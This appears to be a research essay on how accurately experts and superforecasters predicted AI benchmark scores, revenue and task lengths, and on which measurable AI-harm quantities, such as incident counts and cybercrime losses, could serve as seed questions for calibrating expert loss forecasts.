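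The median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath came close to the outcome of 40.7% by chance, because it combined a group that guessed too low with a larger group that guessed too high. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. The earlier group's median was about 30 percentage points too low, and the later group's was about 10 points too high. An analyst who keeps an incident survey open for seven weeks should record the date of every answer, because one large incident could divide the panel in the same way.

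Other forecasters also guessed too high on the same question. In one snapshot of *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 15 people had a combined median forecast of 65.7%, with quartiles of 52% and 78.5%. The outcome was below the lower quartile.

Outdated starting figures explain part of the other errors. The survey listed the best Cybench score as 35% because its organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The revenue figure of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the end-of-year total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times. Applying that growth to the newer figure would give about $22 billion, which is closer but still far below $30.4 billion.

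### Forecasts that fail before their deadline

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had also made five formal forecasts as a LEAP panelist. Three outcomes fell inside Todd's intervals, and the other two forecasts were too low. One of those two was that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they had already reached 94% by September.

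If Todd's intervals ran between the quartiles that LEAP usually asks for, about half of the outcomes should have fallen inside them, so three out of five is a good result. But two of the three were provisional, because they concerned what AI revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete would be at the end of 2026.

Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert expected a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and that only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. Models passed both scores about four years early. The panel's forecasts for hard programming problems became outdated even faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hardest part of a benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon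 after the survey closed on December 20, 2025. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The median forecast for 2026 therefore amounted to about two problems, and two or three lucky solutions would have made a large difference.

In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. The forecast has not yet been proved wrong, but AI was only 18 minutes short of the median with more than seven months left in the year.

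Scoring such forecasts before their deadline makes underestimates look more common than they are. If the question is the best score by the end of 2026, a forecast is proved too low as soon as a model beats it, but can't be proved too high until the year ends. Forecasts of the year's largest AI loss would have the same problem, since a disaster in March could already prove some of them too low. This bias can't explain all of the error on FrontierMath, but the end-of-2025 survey better shows how often forecasts err in each direction because all of its questions came due together.

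A change in measurement can also look like a forecasting error. Todd says that most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the true figure was 5.7%. But the panel had seen a starting figure of 2%, so these panelists expected the share to double. Researchers later revised the starting figure to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised figure, the share grew by about 40%, so the panelists underestimated the level but overestimated the growth.

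Earlier surveys don't all show underestimation either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed an older survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted 32 milestones, and judged their overall expectations of progress "just right". By contrast, Todd reports that the median researcher in a December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054, whereas AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Even that doesn't show that the researchers' ranges were too narrow, because someone with a median of 2054 might have given a solution by 2026 a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance. We would need their lower quantiles to know which.

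### Widening a shifted range

Widening an expert's ranges in both directions can raise the hit rate to 90% but still leave the 95th percentile wrong if the ranges are too low or too high overall. Suppose an expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million for the cost of many kinds of incident, but the true costs follow a lognormal distribution with percentiles of $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. The expert's ranges have the right width on a log scale, but half of the true costs exceed the stated 95th percentile.

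| Correction | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | True values above the range | True values below the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million | 50% | 0.05% |
| Widen until 90% fall inside | $0.17 million | $10 million | $600 million | 10% | Almost none |
| Widen until the 95th percentile is right | $0.1 million | $10 million | $1 billion | 5% | Almost none |
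| Multiply everything by ten | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion | 5% | 5% |

The intervals in the second row would pass a test that counted only how many true values fell inside them. But true values exceed the upper bound twice as often as they should, and an insurer relying on it would hold $600 million when it needed $1 billion. In the third row, the upper bound is right by accident and the lower bound is 100 times too low. Only the adjustment in the last row corrects the median, because it shifts the whole interval, while the other two just widen it.

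Correcting a shift requires knowing its direction and size, which vary widely between questions. In the 2025 survey, revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast. Multiplying the forecast for public concern by 1.9 would raise it from 2% to 3.8%, further from the true figure of 0.625%. Clemen and Lichtendahl's method for correcting expert forecasts can handle a shift because it has a separate multiplier for the median. But the analyst would have to estimate that multiplier from questions much like the target, since an expert who underestimated AI's ability at mathematics may overestimate the damage from AI fraud.

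### Does skill at forecasting capabilities carry over to harm?

Benchmark scores would make convenient seed questions because they are published often, are easy to check and concern a subject that AI specialists know well. But there are several reasons to doubt that benchmark forecasts would show an analyst whether to trust an expert's 95th percentile for losses.

The 2025 survey gives some evidence that calibration on benchmarks doesn't carry over to real-world effects. Forecasters' 80% ranges contained the true value 81% of the time on the five benchmarks, but only 65% of the time on revenue and public concern, although mostly the same people answered. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on real-world effects, and they would have even less on severe incidents. But the survey had only two real-world questions, so one remarkable year of revenue growth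 could easily explain the difference.

In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Siding with the better short-term forecasters therefore can't settle the argument about existential risk, because they hold no distinctive view. Their risk estimates could still be more accurate than other people's, but testing that would require outcomes that aren't known yet.

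A forecaster could also be very good at predicting AI capabilities and know nothing about the other things that determine losses. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will solve 82% of Cybench still has to judge how many criminals will use it, how quickly victims will improve their defences, and how much of the damage will be reported. OpenAI's ratings of the risks from its own models are only slightly closer to measuring harm. The median respondent in the 2025 survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", and Epoch AI lists the question as resolved "yes". The rating describes what a model could help someone do, so it can rise without anybody being hurt. It also depends on the company's definitions, and in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the question as ambiguous because OpenAI had just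 replaced its rating system.

Some forecasting skill is probably general, however. An expert who habitually gives far too narrow ranges is likely to do so on any subject, and a dozen benchmark questions might be enough to reveal this. Someone who badly underestimates what AI can do will also tend to underestimate the harms that depend on those capabilities. So capability questions may help identify the worst forecasters on a panel, even if they can't identify the best judge of losses.

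If 30 experts each answered 15 capability questions and 15 harm questions, an analyst could test whether the same people did well on both. A correlation above about 0.36 between the two sets of scores would be unlikely to arise by chance. AI forecasting systems could answer many more questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that these systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other types of question.

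### Better seed questions about harm

Some questions about harm have already come due, but most are of little use for checking quantiles. One of the test questions in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, was whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country to an AI cyberattack before 2025. When the answer to such a question is no, squared-error scoring hardly distinguishes a forecast of 0.1% from one of 2%. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Questions about a quantity that takes a new value every month or year are more informative.

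Yearly counts in the AI Incident Database are the easiest place to start. The counts are in the hundreds, so experts can give three sensible percentiles, and anyone can look up the answer. The experts' forecasts can also be compared with a statistical model fitted to the database, which projects 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030. Over five years, that means growth of 43% to 62% a year, and the 55% increase in 2025 is within that range. The model is a Poisson regression in which the expected count grows by a constant factor each year, except that the growth rate changes around 2021. It gives extra weight to recent years.

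The projection's 90% range is hard to trust. Its makers tested the method on 2022 to 2024 and used the errors to adjust the width of the range, so the adjustment rests on only three outcomes. The model did much better than a simple average of recent years in 2024, when incidents surged, but it didn't beat that average every year. It also assumes that growth will continue without limit. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about the growth rate, and little of it comes from chance variation in the count. With an expected count of 362, Poisson variation alone would give a 90% range of about 331 to 393, while the actual count rose by about 130 in a single year.

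The counts also measure reporting as much as harm. A single person compiled about half of the reports, so the total could fall if that person stopped, even in a year when AI did more damage. Editors keep adding incidents long after they happen, so a question about "incidents in 2027" must name the day the analyst will read the database. A chatbot's bad refund advice and a hospital outage each count as one incident, so an expert who does well on these questions has shown some skill at forecasting the frequency of incidents but not their severity.

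Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI are useful because they are measured in dollars. Official figures go back years, and LEAP's experts have already forecast the total for 2026. However, the total covers all reported cybercrime, and victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI. A single disaster would also have little effect on the total. A $1 billion incident would have raised the 2025 figure by about 5%, whereas the total had been growing by an average of 27% a year since 2022. The question therefore tests whether an expert can judge a trend. Since simple extrapolation also did well in the 2022 tournament, the analyst should score it alongside the experts to see whether they improve on it.

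The largest single loss from an AI incident in a year is closest to what insurers and regulators want to know. It has a long upper tail, so a good record of forecasting it would be evidence that an expert's 95th percentiles are well calibrated. But it produces only one answer a year, and checking a 95th percentile takes dozens. The answer can also depend on whether legal settlements count as losses. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement would probably be the largest loss of its year if they do, and the largest could be many times smaller if they don't. Companies may also hide a loss or revise it for years, so the question should ask about the largest loss that named sources report by a fixed date.

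An analyst could get more answers by asking for the largest reported loss in each of ten industries every quarter, which would give 40 values a year. One faulty model used across industries could still raise many of them at once. An industry with no reported loss in a quarter would give a value of zero, which doesn't fit the classical model's continuous distributions, so it would be best to choose industries where such losses are already common.
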